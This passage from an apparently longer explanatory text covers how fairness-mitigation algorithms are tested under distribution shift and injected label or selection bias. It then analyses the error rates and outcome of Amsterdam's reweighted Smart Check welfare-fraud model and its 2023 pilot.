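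The remedy is to split the original records before resampling each part separately. The adversarial version splits first, then trains the forest on one part and resamples only the other. Shifting training and test data separately also prevents the problem, but only if the split comes before the resampling.

### Rankings that change with the settings

Bhanot and colleagues used one type of model, a random forest, in the 2022 study. Ganesh and colleagues studied how much such choices affect comparisons between mitigation algorithms. They took seven in-processing algorithms from an earlier benchmark that had used a single group of settings. In that benchmark, HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence on group membership, ranked best overall. Ganesh and colleagues reran the comparison with different batch sizes (the number of records the model processes at once), learning rates and network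 designs.

HSIC's lead on the Adult data depended on the benchmark's settings. Under other settings, DiffDP, which directly penalises differences in selection rates, did as well or better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the usual leaders failed to train properly, and the previously unremarkable LAFTR and AdvDebias achieved good fairness scores.

The results also depended on the dataset. HSIC was not the clear winner on two small datasets, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. HSIC estimates dependence by comparing the records within a batch, and the benchmark used smaller batches for small datasets. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but was competitive on COMPAS. When Ganesh and colleagues compared each algorithm's best results across all the settings they tried, several algorithms were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German one.

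They suggest choosing between similar algorithms on other grounds, such as speed or how arbitrary the decisions are. On the Adult data without mitigation, 17% of people received different predictions from different models of similar accuracy. With mitigation, the figure was between 28% and 47%, depending on the algorithm.

### Newer tests under shift

Parikh and colleagues tested in-processing methods that remove information about group from a model's internal representation of each person. One version makes representations similar across whole groups, which implies demographic parity. Another does so only among people with the same outcome, which implies equalized odds. They equalized the base rates in some datasets and widened the gap in others by deleting 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. Deleting half of these cases doubles the odds ratio, which proportional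 fitting can't do.

These are the results on Dutch census data with half of those cases deleted:

| | AUC | Gap in selection rates | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Alike across whole groups | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Alike among people with the same outcome | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The researchers then trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them, without retraining, on data with increasingly unequal ones. The gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19 for models whose representations were alike across whole groups. For models whose representations were alike across groups only among people with the same outcome, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, as Asiaee and Aryan's theorem predicts. The test data satisfied the theorem's assumption by design, so the result provides little evidence about places where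 patients with the same disease look different.

Asiaee and Aryan also offer a post-processing remedy for selection rates that drift apart. It estimates each group's new base rate from unlabelled records, corrects the predicted probabilities, and chooses a cut-off for each group that equalises selection rates. They tried it on Adult data resampled to new base rates:

| New base rates | Gap in selection rates, unadjusted | Gap, adjusted | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, adjusted |
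|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 0.149 | 0.004 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 15% and 40% | 0.189 | 0.013 | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| 8% and 45% | 0.216 | 0.006 | – | 80.6% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the separate cut-offs. On synthetic data, choosing them without correcting the probabilities left a gap of 0.023, compared with 0.020 for the full method. Equalising selection rates on this data raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

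*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) trained models on Adult data in which 10% to 30% of people were women and tested them on data in which half were. A fairness penalty cut the gap in selection rates from about 0.08 to almost zero, while accuracy fell from about 83% to 78.5%. About 21% of people in such a test set earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a high income for nobody would have no gap and be right about 79% of the time. The "fair" models may therefore have been as useless as the extreme ones in the hospital study.

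Excluding failed runs can also make an algorithm look better than it is. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulated changes in group share on the Adult and COMPAS data without retraining. One of the methods it compared, Shifty, returns no model when it can't find a solution. The paper excluded those runs, which made up as many as five of the ten in some settings. A developer who chose Shifty based on the remaining runs might get no model.

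All these simulations change the mix of people in the data without changing the data about each person. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) instead tested seven fairness algorithms and four ordinary ones on naturally occurring changes in five datasets, and found that such drift is not trivial. *FairSelect* (2026) used more controlled data, with synthetic clinical datasets that each contain one kind of bias. It matched each bias to the correction that a particular algorithm makes, so a good score confirms that the algorithm works on the problem it was built for. A hospital with several unknown biases can't assume that it has that problem.

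## Testing bias-mitigation algorithms by adding known bias to clean data

The Fairness Auditor scored every model against the dataset's own labels, so it couldn't reveal errors in them. Researchers who want to know whether an algorithm corrects such errors usually add the errors to clean data themselves, a method called bias injection:

1. Treat a dataset as correct and split it into training and test records.
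2. Corrupt the training records in a known way, for example by relabelling 20% of one group's positive cases as negative.
3. Apply a bias-mitigation algorithm and train a model.
4. Score the model on the clean test records, and again on test records with the same corruption.
5. Repeat with more corruption.

An auditor with biased data would see only the corrupted score. The clean score shows whether the algorithm helped.

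### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when a fairness constraint can undo bias in training data. Their model has an advantaged group, here G, with correct data, and a disadvantaged group, here H, whose data can go wrong in three ways:

- Only a fraction β₊ of H's qualified people appear in the data.
- Only a fraction β₋ of H's unqualified people appear.
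- Labellers mark a fraction ν of the qualified people who do appear as unqualified.

The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group. It misclassifies a fraction η of people, spread evenly, because the recorded features don't fully determine who is qualified.

Suppose G has 1,200 people and H has 600, and half of each group look suitable on paper. Two-thirds of those who look suitable are qualified, as are one-third of the others. The best classifier accepts everyone who looks suitable and is wrong a third of the time. Then two-thirds of H's qualified people go missing from the training data:

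| Group H | Qualified, true | Unqualified, true | Qualified, in biased data | Unqualified, in biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look suitable | 200 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Don't look suitable | 100 | 200 | 33 | 200 |

In the biased data, most people in H who look suitable are unqualified, so a model trained only for accuracy will reject everyone in H. This produces 100 errors, compared with 133 for the best classifier.

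Suppose the developer requires equal true positive rates (TPRs) in the two groups, a criterion called equality of opportunity. The best classifier still meets this requirement. It accepts 67% of the qualified people in G and 67 of the 100 who remain in H, because qualified people went missing at the same rate whether or not they looked suitable. A model that rejects everyone in H has a TPR of zero there, so it would have to reject everyone in G too. That would add 200 errors in G to avoid 33 in H, so constrained training picks the best classifier.

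The general proof has two steps. If a classifier rejects some people who look suitable and accepts some who don't, it can correct both mistakes in proportion, which keeps its TPR the same and reduces its errors even on the biased data. This leaves only classifiers that are too strict, or too lenient, by the same amount in both groups. Their errors change in a straight line with that amount, so the minimum lies at one of three points: the best classifier, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone. If r is H's share of the population, the best classifier wins when

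(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first condition rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out accepting everyone. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.19 and 0.41.

The conditions are easy to meet when H is small. If H is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, they hold even when labellers mark almost every qualified person in H as unqualified. But if H is half the population and η is 40%, recovery fails once two-thirds of H's qualified people are missing. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient. They also showed that the conditions remain sufficient if the error rate varies from person to person but never exceeds η.

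Other methods recover the best classifier from fewer kinds of bias:

| | Missing people | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal TPRs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighing | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because the best classifier accepts some qualified people who are mislabeled as unqualified, and these people count as false positives. The same thing happened with the "equal" classifier in the screening example.

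Reweighing can fail when two errors in the data cancel out. In Blum and Stangl's version, it raises the weight of H's positive cases until H's base rate matches G's. Suppose both groups have a true base rate of 25%, H has 200 qualified and 600 unqualified people, and a good model could tell them apart perfectly. If the data omit 400 of the unqualified people and labellers mark half of the qualified people as unqualified, the data show 100 qualified people out of 400. The base rate is still 25%, so reweighing changes nothing. But half of the qualified people now have the wrong label, so accepting all 200 of them is no more accurate on this data than rejecting them.

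Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity altogether. They are right when people are missing from the data. In the first example, the best classifier accepts 50% of G but only 167 of the 400 people left in H, or 42%, so it violates demographic parity. But wrong labels alone don't change how many people a classifier accepts, so the best classifier would still satisfy demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which a demographic parity constraint recovers the best classifier.

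### A trade-off that appears only on biased labels

Biased test data can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy, as developers often say it does, even when it increases accuracy. In the first example, rejecting everyone in H is 75% accurate for that group on the biased data but 50% accurate on the true data. The best classifier is 67% accurate for H on both. A developer who tested on the biased data would think that the fairness constraint lowered accuracy in H by eight points, when it actually raised it by 17.

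In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated data in which the two groups had equal base rates, added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, and scored six models on both biased and clean test data. On the clean data, fairness and accuracy generally rose together.

Selection bias was the exception, in that most of the fairness methods failed to correct it. Only one model was unaffected, because it measured its gap in selection rates on a separate set of unbiased, unlabelled records. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, objected that it was not obvious how to gather such records and that all the experiments used synthetic data.

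Favier and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. Label bias doesn't distort a model's measured gap in selection rates, so if the true base rates are equal, closing that gap moves the model towards the right answer. Selection bias does distort the gap, and in the example of G and H, the best classifier has an eight-point gap on the biased data. An algorithm that closed it would have to accept people in H whom the best classifier rejects.

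Favier and colleagues show that reweighing's weights reverse a particular kind of selection bias, so in theory it should correct for people missing from the data but not for wrong labels. Blum and Stangl get a more favourable result for wrong labels, but in a simpler setting, where a model only has to separate people who look suitable from those who don't, and roughly correct weights are enough.

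They also show that undoing either kind of bias amounts to giving each group its own cut-off, though the biased data alone isn't enough to determine the right cut-offs.

### Which fairness criteria survive which errors

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies whether a fairness criterion that a developer enforces on biased data also holds on clean data.

| Error in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal TPRs | Equal FPRs |
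|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Broken |
| Some unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | Holds | Usually broken | Holds |
| Disadvantaged group's scores too low | Usually broken | Usually broken | Usually broken |

Each criterion depends on different parts of the data. In the first row, everyone in the disadvantaged group with a "qualified" label really is qualified, so the TPR is still correct. In the second row, everyone in the advantaged group with an "unqualified" label really is unqualified, so the false positive rate (FPR) is still correct. Demographic parity uses no labels. Equalized odds depends on both rates, so in theory it fails in both rows. When the scores are wrong, equal TPRs still hold if the errors affect only unqualified people, and equal FPRs still hold if the errors affect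 only qualified people.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested the case in the table's first row on US credit scores for Black and white borrowers. They treated the recorded repayment rates as correct, then lowered the rates for Black borrowers in the training data. The gap in false positive rates on clean data rose from below one percentage point to about four, while demographic parity and equal true positive rates held.

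Results on a German credit dataset differed from the theory in the second row. Equal TPRs held even after the researchers relabelled unqualified people over 30, the advantaged group, as qualified. One reason is that these people made up only 15% of the dataset, so there were few labels to change.

A classifier can satisfy a fairness criterion while its decisions get worse. In the credit experiment, the cut-offs for both groups rose as the bias increased, so the lender turned away people it should have approved. Blum and Stangl's theorem gives a more favorable result, but for a model with only two levels of risk, where any cut-off between the two gives the same decisions. Real credit scores vary smoothly, so even a small change in the cut-off changes the decision for some applicants. Sharma and Deshpande extended the theorem to arbitrary data, but they had to let the classifier abstain on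 some cases or assume that the best classifier was robust. The fairness constraints still did some good in the credit experiment, because without them the lender would have rejected all Black applicants at fairly low levels of bias.

### How much data recovery takes

Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) introduces software to test such results on samples of realistic size. In its six stages, the user chooses or generates a dataset, injects bias into the training part, chooses a type of model, applies a mitigation algorithm, calculates metrics and plots the results.

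The researchers recreated Blum and Stangl's setting with synthetic data. The disadvantaged group made up 20% of the population, and η was 40%. They deleted increasing shares of that group's positive cases and trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under an equalized-odds constraint. They then counted how often it made the same decision as the best classifier, repeating each test 50 times.

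| Training records | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 records and 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive cases missing, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of people in that group. With 3,000 records, an ordinary model did better than the constrained one when 20% or fewer of the positive cases were missing. Many real datasets are this small and only moderately biased, so the constraint could easily do more harm than good.

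The test was hard, however, because with η at 40%, even the best classifier is right only 60% of the time. A model should need fewer records when the outcome is easier to predict. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less, because a post-processing method gave very similar results.

Unequal base rates cause a problem that more data can't solve. If the best classifier accepts a share p of a group, its TPR there is

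TPR = p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η].

If each person's true label has a 40% chance of differing from the best classifier's decision (η = 40%), that classifier's true positive rate is 60% in a group where it accepts half the people and 86% in a group where it accepts 80%. The best classifier therefore violates equalized odds even on data with no added bias, and an algorithm that enforces equalized odds has to choose a different one. When Akpinar and colleagues tested acceptance rates of 50% for the disadvantaged group and 80% for the other, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 42% of the disadvantaged group, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

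The constrained model also struggled with other kinds of bias:

- When the researchers deleted 99% of the disadvantaged group's records, whatever the outcome, agreement for that group fell to 69%. Only about 60 of its 6,000 training records were left.
- When one group had noisier labels than the other, agreement fell as the difference grew. The best classifier no longer had equal error rates on the training data, so the constraint excluded it.
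- When one of the three features was missing for everyone in the disadvantaged group, agreement fell to 64%. It stayed above 95% for most smaller amounts of missing data.

One of the sandbox's plots shows how biased test data can make an algorithm look better than it is. Akpinar and colleagues deleted more and more records from one group and applied an algorithm that removes the correlation between group membership and the other features. As the bias increased, the model's accuracy seemed to improve on the biased data but did not improve significantly on the clean data.

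A calculation suggests how this could happen. If half of a group is qualified and 90% of the qualified people are missing from the data, a model that rejects everyone is 91% accurate for the people who remain but 50% accurate for the whole group. The opposite mistake is also possible. In the 2026 experiments on face outlines, an algorithm that nearly closed the true gap appeared to widen it.

### Nine algorithms under injected bias

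In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) used Blum and Stangl's model to compare nine mitigation algorithms on the Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing datasets and one synthetic dataset. They kept between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive cases and varied the share of its negative cases over the same range, in 100 combinations. Separately, they relabelled between 0% and 90% of the group's positive cases as negative, which brought the total to 110 versions of each training set. They trained each algorithm five times on every version and always tested it on the original test data.

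Many of the algorithms started out fairer than an ordinary logistic regression, though somewhat less accurate. As the bias grew, they became both less fair and less accurate than the regression. The prejudice remover, which adds a penalty during training, did so badly on COMPAS that its results fell outside the plot. The ordinary logistic regression stayed fairly stable and was often fairer than many of the algorithms designed for fairness.

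Three algorithms remained effective on all the datasets: reweighing, an adaptive version of it, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models under changing penalties and chooses among them at random for each prediction. The adaptive version and exponentiated gradient also produced smaller gaps between groups than ordinary reweighing.

The arithmetic of reweighing helps to explain its stability. In the earlier example of groups E and F, 100 of the 500 people in F had the outcome. If 90 of those 100 are missing from the data, F's recorded base rate falls from 20% to 2.4%, but its reweighted base rate falls only from 40% to 34%. The model therefore trains on a similar balance of cases with or without the bias. However, each of the ten remaining people with the outcome now counts 14 times, so the results depend heavily on who those ten are.

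Sharma and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of a reweighed model when people are missing. Given enough data, the error is at most about

16/α³ × the best possible error,

where α is the size of the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. This limit is too loose to explain the experiments. Even in perfectly balanced data, where α is 1, it allows 16 times the best possible error, and for the Adult data the multiplier is in the tens of thousands.

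They have no proof for exponentiated gradient, but suggest that its randomness may help. Grid search, a deterministic version of the same algorithm, was very unstable. Akpinar and colleagues used grid search in their sandbox, so some of their results for other kinds of bias may be due to the algorithm as well as the constraint. For example, the constrained model and the post-processing method gave different results when one feature was missing.

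### Why reweighing did worse on the shifted datasets

In the 81 shifted versions of the Adult data, reweighing almost never produced a fair model, yet Sharma and colleagues count it among the most reliable algorithms. One reason is that they were looking for stability, and an algorithm that leaves a large gap in every scenario is stable even though it always fails a fixed threshold like the 0.1 that Bhanot and colleagues used.

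The two studies also measured equalized odds differently. Bhanot and colleagues took the larger of the gaps in FPR and TPR, while Sharma and colleagues took the average of the gaps in FPR and FNR. A model with gaps of 0.14 and 0.04 would fail the first test with a score of 0.14 but score 0.09 on the second.

The type of model may also matter. Sharma and colleagues used logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, while Bhanot and colleagues used random forests. Favier and colleagues also used random forests when they tested several algorithms on synthetic data. Reweighing performed worse than they expected, even on selection bias, which it should correct. They suspect that random forests respond less to weights than other models do. None of these studies compared model types directly, so a developer who plans to use reweighing with a random forest should test that combination.

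In the same experiment, adversarial debiasing, which changes how the model is trained, was the best method against label bias but did poorly against selection bias. This result also supported the theory.

### Whether invented bias resembles the real kind

The "clean" data in these experiments may already be biased. Sharma and colleagues treat the original COMPAS test labels as correct, but those labels record arrests rather than crimes. Their COMPAS results show how well an algorithm withstands added errors, but not whether it corrects errors already in the labels. Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using only synthetic data in their sandbox unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in a real dataset.

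Legast, Fouss and Calders inject label and selection bias into real datasets that initially show little discrimination. They find that the type of bias and other characteristics of the dataset both affect which interventions work. Low measured discrimination doesn't guarantee correct labels, though, since two biases can cancel each other out.

The injected errors are also simpler than real ones. In most of these experiments, a person's chance of being mislabelled or left out depends only on their group and true outcome. In the Dutch childcare benefits data, a person's chance of appearing could depend on what their neighbours noticed and whether they reported it. If qualified people with unusual records are more likely to be left out, the best classifier's TPR on the biased data no longer matches its true TPR, and Blum and Stangl's proof fails at its first step.

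Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, used human errors instead of simulated ones. They took records of high school students, including whether each had passed an exam, and asked people to estimate the students' performance from short descriptions. Each student has both a real outcome and a human judgement of it, so a developer can train a model on the judgements, apply a mitigation algorithm and score the predictions against the exam results. Some algorithms that did well in conventional tests did less well against the real outcomes. Favier and colleagues cite the dataset as further evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness comes partly from measuring both on biased labels.

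*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) reports that the judges in this dataset were biased against men. A developer who assumed that women were the disadvantaged group, as researchers usually do with the Adult data, could have made the model even more biased against men. Judging a student from a short description is also an artificial task, and people may make different errors in it than an employer or a caseworker who knows more about the person and has more at stake.

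## Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias from a welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam reweighted a model's training data to remove bias and then tried the model on real welfare applicants. The model, Smart Check, predicted which applications deserved an investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Officials projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to repay the excess.

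The most detailed account of the results is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests, and officials ran them on the real data. The city returned confusion matrices for eight ways of dividing the applicants, such as by sex and citizenship, on three datasets, before and after reweighting. The journalists had to place some trust in the city's results. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, so some records in the new test set may have been used to train the model, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

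### The model and its labels

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

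According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and an investigation could delay payments people needed.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so it covered only people caseworkers had already suspected. More than half of these records had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people. The model could learn any bias in the caseworkers' labels.

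It is also unclear what the label measured, and the city admitted that it was open to interpretation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave figures showing that more than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to an MIT Technology Review story that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Both figures can be right if investigators labelled some cases worthy of investigation without finding anything wrong, or if the figures cover different investigations. In the first case, a model could predict the label well and still be poor at finding incorrect applications.

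### The share of a whole group wrongly flagged

The city judged fairness by the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags:

share wrongly flagged = false positives / everyone in the group = (1 − base rate) × FPR.

Lighthouse Reports calls this the false positive share. The city chose its metric because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged, as too focused on the model's efficiency.

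Lighthouse Reports published figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| FPR | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
| FDR (one minus PPV) | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |
| Base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% | 1.27 |
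| FNR | 40.8% | 55.6% | 0.73 |

The city's metric was the share of each group wrongly flagged, and by that measure the model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. Among people labeled as not meriting investigation, it was 70% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants. The city's metric gives a smaller gap because the labels put a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants in that category. Lowering the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7% would have made the two groups equal by the city's metric, but the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%.

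Label bias could make the metric more misleading. If 10% of the non-Dutch applicants counted as correctly flagged had done nothing to merit a flag, the true share wrongly flagged would be 21.2%, which is 55% above the Dutch figure.

The model was also weak. It flagged 59% of the non-Dutch applicants who merited investigation and 44% of those who did not. Its decisions were right for 58% of non-Dutch applicants, whereas flagging all of them would have been right for 60%.

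### Which data the figures describe

Lighthouse Reports does not identify the dataset behind these figures. The base rates of 60% and 47% suggest that they come from the training and test data, where more than half of the records were investigation-worthy. The shares flagged also suggest this. If the model had flagged 35% to 53% of real applicants, that would have been five to eight times the caseworkers' 7%, and the city could hardly have written in the register that Smart Check would reduce unnecessary investigations.

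But the ratio of 1.29 is close to a result from the city's first test on ordinary applications, in which the model was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship. The match may be a coincidence, since a gap in one dataset can easily reappear in another. It more likely comes from the training and test data, but the published account doesn't confirm this.

### From the first test to the pilot

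The city first tested the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often than Dutch citizens. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

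The team then adjusted the weights of the training data by nationality, using the same principle as reweighing. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The team did not try to correct other gaps. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the FPR gap between full-time parents and people without children grew.

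The reweighted model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, and in 2023 the city piloted it on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the register.

| | First test, original model | First test, caseworkers | Pilot, reweighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often wrongly flagged, by sex | Men (14% more) | Women | Women (22% more) |
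| More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | Non-Dutch (30% more) | Dutch | Dutch |

The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the flagged applications were about as likely to merit investigation as those that caseworkers used to pick.

### What checking only the flagged cases can show

If experts re-investigated only flagged applications, the city could calculate the share flagged, the share wrongly flagged and the FDR, but not the FPR, the FNR or the base rate, which also depend on the unflagged cases. A practical advantage of the city's metric is therefore that it doesn't require experts to re-investigate unflagged applications.

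Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 applicants and investigators find that 100 of them merited investigation. The share of all applicants wrongly flagged is then 10%, and the FDR is 50%. If none of the other 800 merited investigation, the FPR is 100/900, or 11.1%, and the FNR is zero. If 80 of the 800 did, the FPR rises only to 12.2%, but the FNR rises to 44%. When few applicants have done anything wrong, checking flagged cases therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the FPR but little information about whom the model misses.

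The city supplied full confusion matrices for the first test and the pilot, so it must have labelled the unflagged applications somehow. Lighthouse Reports defines true negatives as people the model did not flag and caseworkers also saw no need to investigate. This is a weaker check than an investigation, because an error that both the model and the caseworkers missed is counted as a correct decision.

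The two versions of the model are also hard to compare, because reweighting changes which applications the model flags. If experts re-investigated only the applications that the original model flagged, then some of those flagged by the new version had never been investigated, unless caseworkers had also picked them. The city would have had to have experts check the newly flagged applications before it could be sure that the gap had closed.

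### Why the pilot flagged too many people

Base rates explain much of the increase in investigations. The model learned from data in which about half of the cases were investigation-worthy. If the true share among applicants was 7%, its scores were far too high. Assuming that the features are equally informative in both populations,

true odds = odds implied by the score × (live base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

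A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27. The odds of meriting investigation were even in the training data but 7 to 93 in live use, so the score's odds must be multiplied by 0.075, which gives a true chance of about 9%. The model would have flagged anyone with at least that chance of meriting investigation. To flag only people with at least an even chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.93.

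Lighthouse Reports agrees that the threshold was probably too low and considers this easy to fix. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not have made the model better at ranking applicants, and the published error rates suggest that it ranked them poorly. With those rates and a 7% base rate, only 9% of flagged non-Dutch applicants and 11% of flagged Dutch applicants would merit investigation. The real percentages may have been higher, because the innocent people in the training data had looked suspicious to a caseworker and were probably harder to distinguish from people who merited investigation than ordinary applicants are.

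### Why the gaps reversed

The mismatch in base rates poorly explains the reversal by nationality. Suppose the reweighted model had wrongly flagged equal shares of both groups in data with base rates of 60% for non-Dutch people and 47% for Dutch people. Its FPR would then be 31% higher for non-Dutch people. If 7% of each group merited investigation in the pilot, the model would also wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants 31% more often, but it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. If the team measured parity on the 2021–22 applications instead, base rates should have hardly mattered. The share of a group that can be wrongly flagged is 97% if 3% merit investigation and 90% if 10% do, so even that difference would change the city's metric by only about 7%.

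The reweighting may have overcorrected. It raised scores for people who resembled Western applicants with a bad record and lowered them for people who resembled non-Western ones. If the two groups differed less in 2023 than in the training data, the correction would have been too strong. Overcorrection would not easily explain the reversal by sex. Men were still worse off when the city tested the reweighted model on the earlier applications, so something else must have changed between that test and the pilot.

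The applicants may have changed between the two sets of applications, which were more than a year apart. The earlier period included pandemic lockdowns, which may have brought different people into the welfare system. If more women in 2023 had harmless features that the model associated with errors, such as several registered addresses, the model would have wrongly flagged more of them.

Chance could account for some of the gap. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%, the 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. The same relative difference would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. Chance may also have affected the first test, and the team judged the reweighted model on applications in which it had already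 found the bias. The near-parity it saw may therefore have been partly luck, as in d-hacking.

Inconsistent labels could also produce both reversals. In the first test, experts rechecked the model's choices knowing that nothing would happen to the applicants. In the pilot, investigators handled real cases, as they had always done with the caseworkers' choices. Women and Dutch nationals were "wrongly flagged" more often in both sets of real cases, while men and non-Dutch people were wrongly flagged more often in the first test. Perhaps investigators were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals when the decision had consequences, which would raise both groups' measured share of wrongly flagged people whether the model or caseworkers had selected the cases. The pattern fits, but this is only a hypothesis because the model also changed between the first test and the pilot. The city could have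 tested it by removing sex and nationality from the files and giving the same files to several investigators.

### Whether closing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports also found that reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongly flagged people but considerably widened the gap in false discovery rate. It says such a result is mathematically guaranteed, and that reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another. The incompatibility theorem is weaker. It shows that the gaps cannot all be zero at once, but they can all shrink.

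This table compares the published figures with those of an invented model that is more accurate. The base rates remain 60% and 47%.

| | Published: non-Dutch, Dutch | Gap | Invented: non-Dutch, Dutch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0%, 34.6% | 18.5 | 48.0%, 39.0% | 9.0 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 17.7%, 13.7% | 4.0 | 12.0%, 11.0% | 1.0 |
| FPR | 43.9%, 25.9% | 18.0 | 30.0%, 20.8% | 9.2 |
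| FDR | 33.3%, 39.6% | 6.3 | 25.0%, 28.2% | 3.2 |

Every gap is substantially smaller, and both groups have fewer false alarms. A developer could get such an improvement from better features or more consistent labels. A trade-off is more likely with reweighting, which adds no information about anyone, but it is not guaranteed. No theorem requires that helping one group harm another. This particular correction widened the gap for parents, and the city could have measured that before the pilot. After the story appeared, a spokesperson said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

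### What the city and its critics concluded

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, though he conceded that the city could not say definitively that the model wasn't discriminating. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

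Some critics had opposed the project regardless of its error rates. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Project overview*, an academic adviser urged the city in early November 2023 to stop, because the algorithm risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. The pilot supports the second point, since the model found errors no more reliably than caseworkers did.

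Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Checking every such group is difficult. If 10% of the pilot's applicants had been non-Western women, there would have been about 160 of them, and if 10% were truly being wrongly flagged, the measured rate could easily have been 6% or 14%. His broader objection, that governments should not use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, doesn't depend on any measurement. Amnesty International holds a similar position. In June 2026 it called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and for public bodies to stop using them immediately, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International*.

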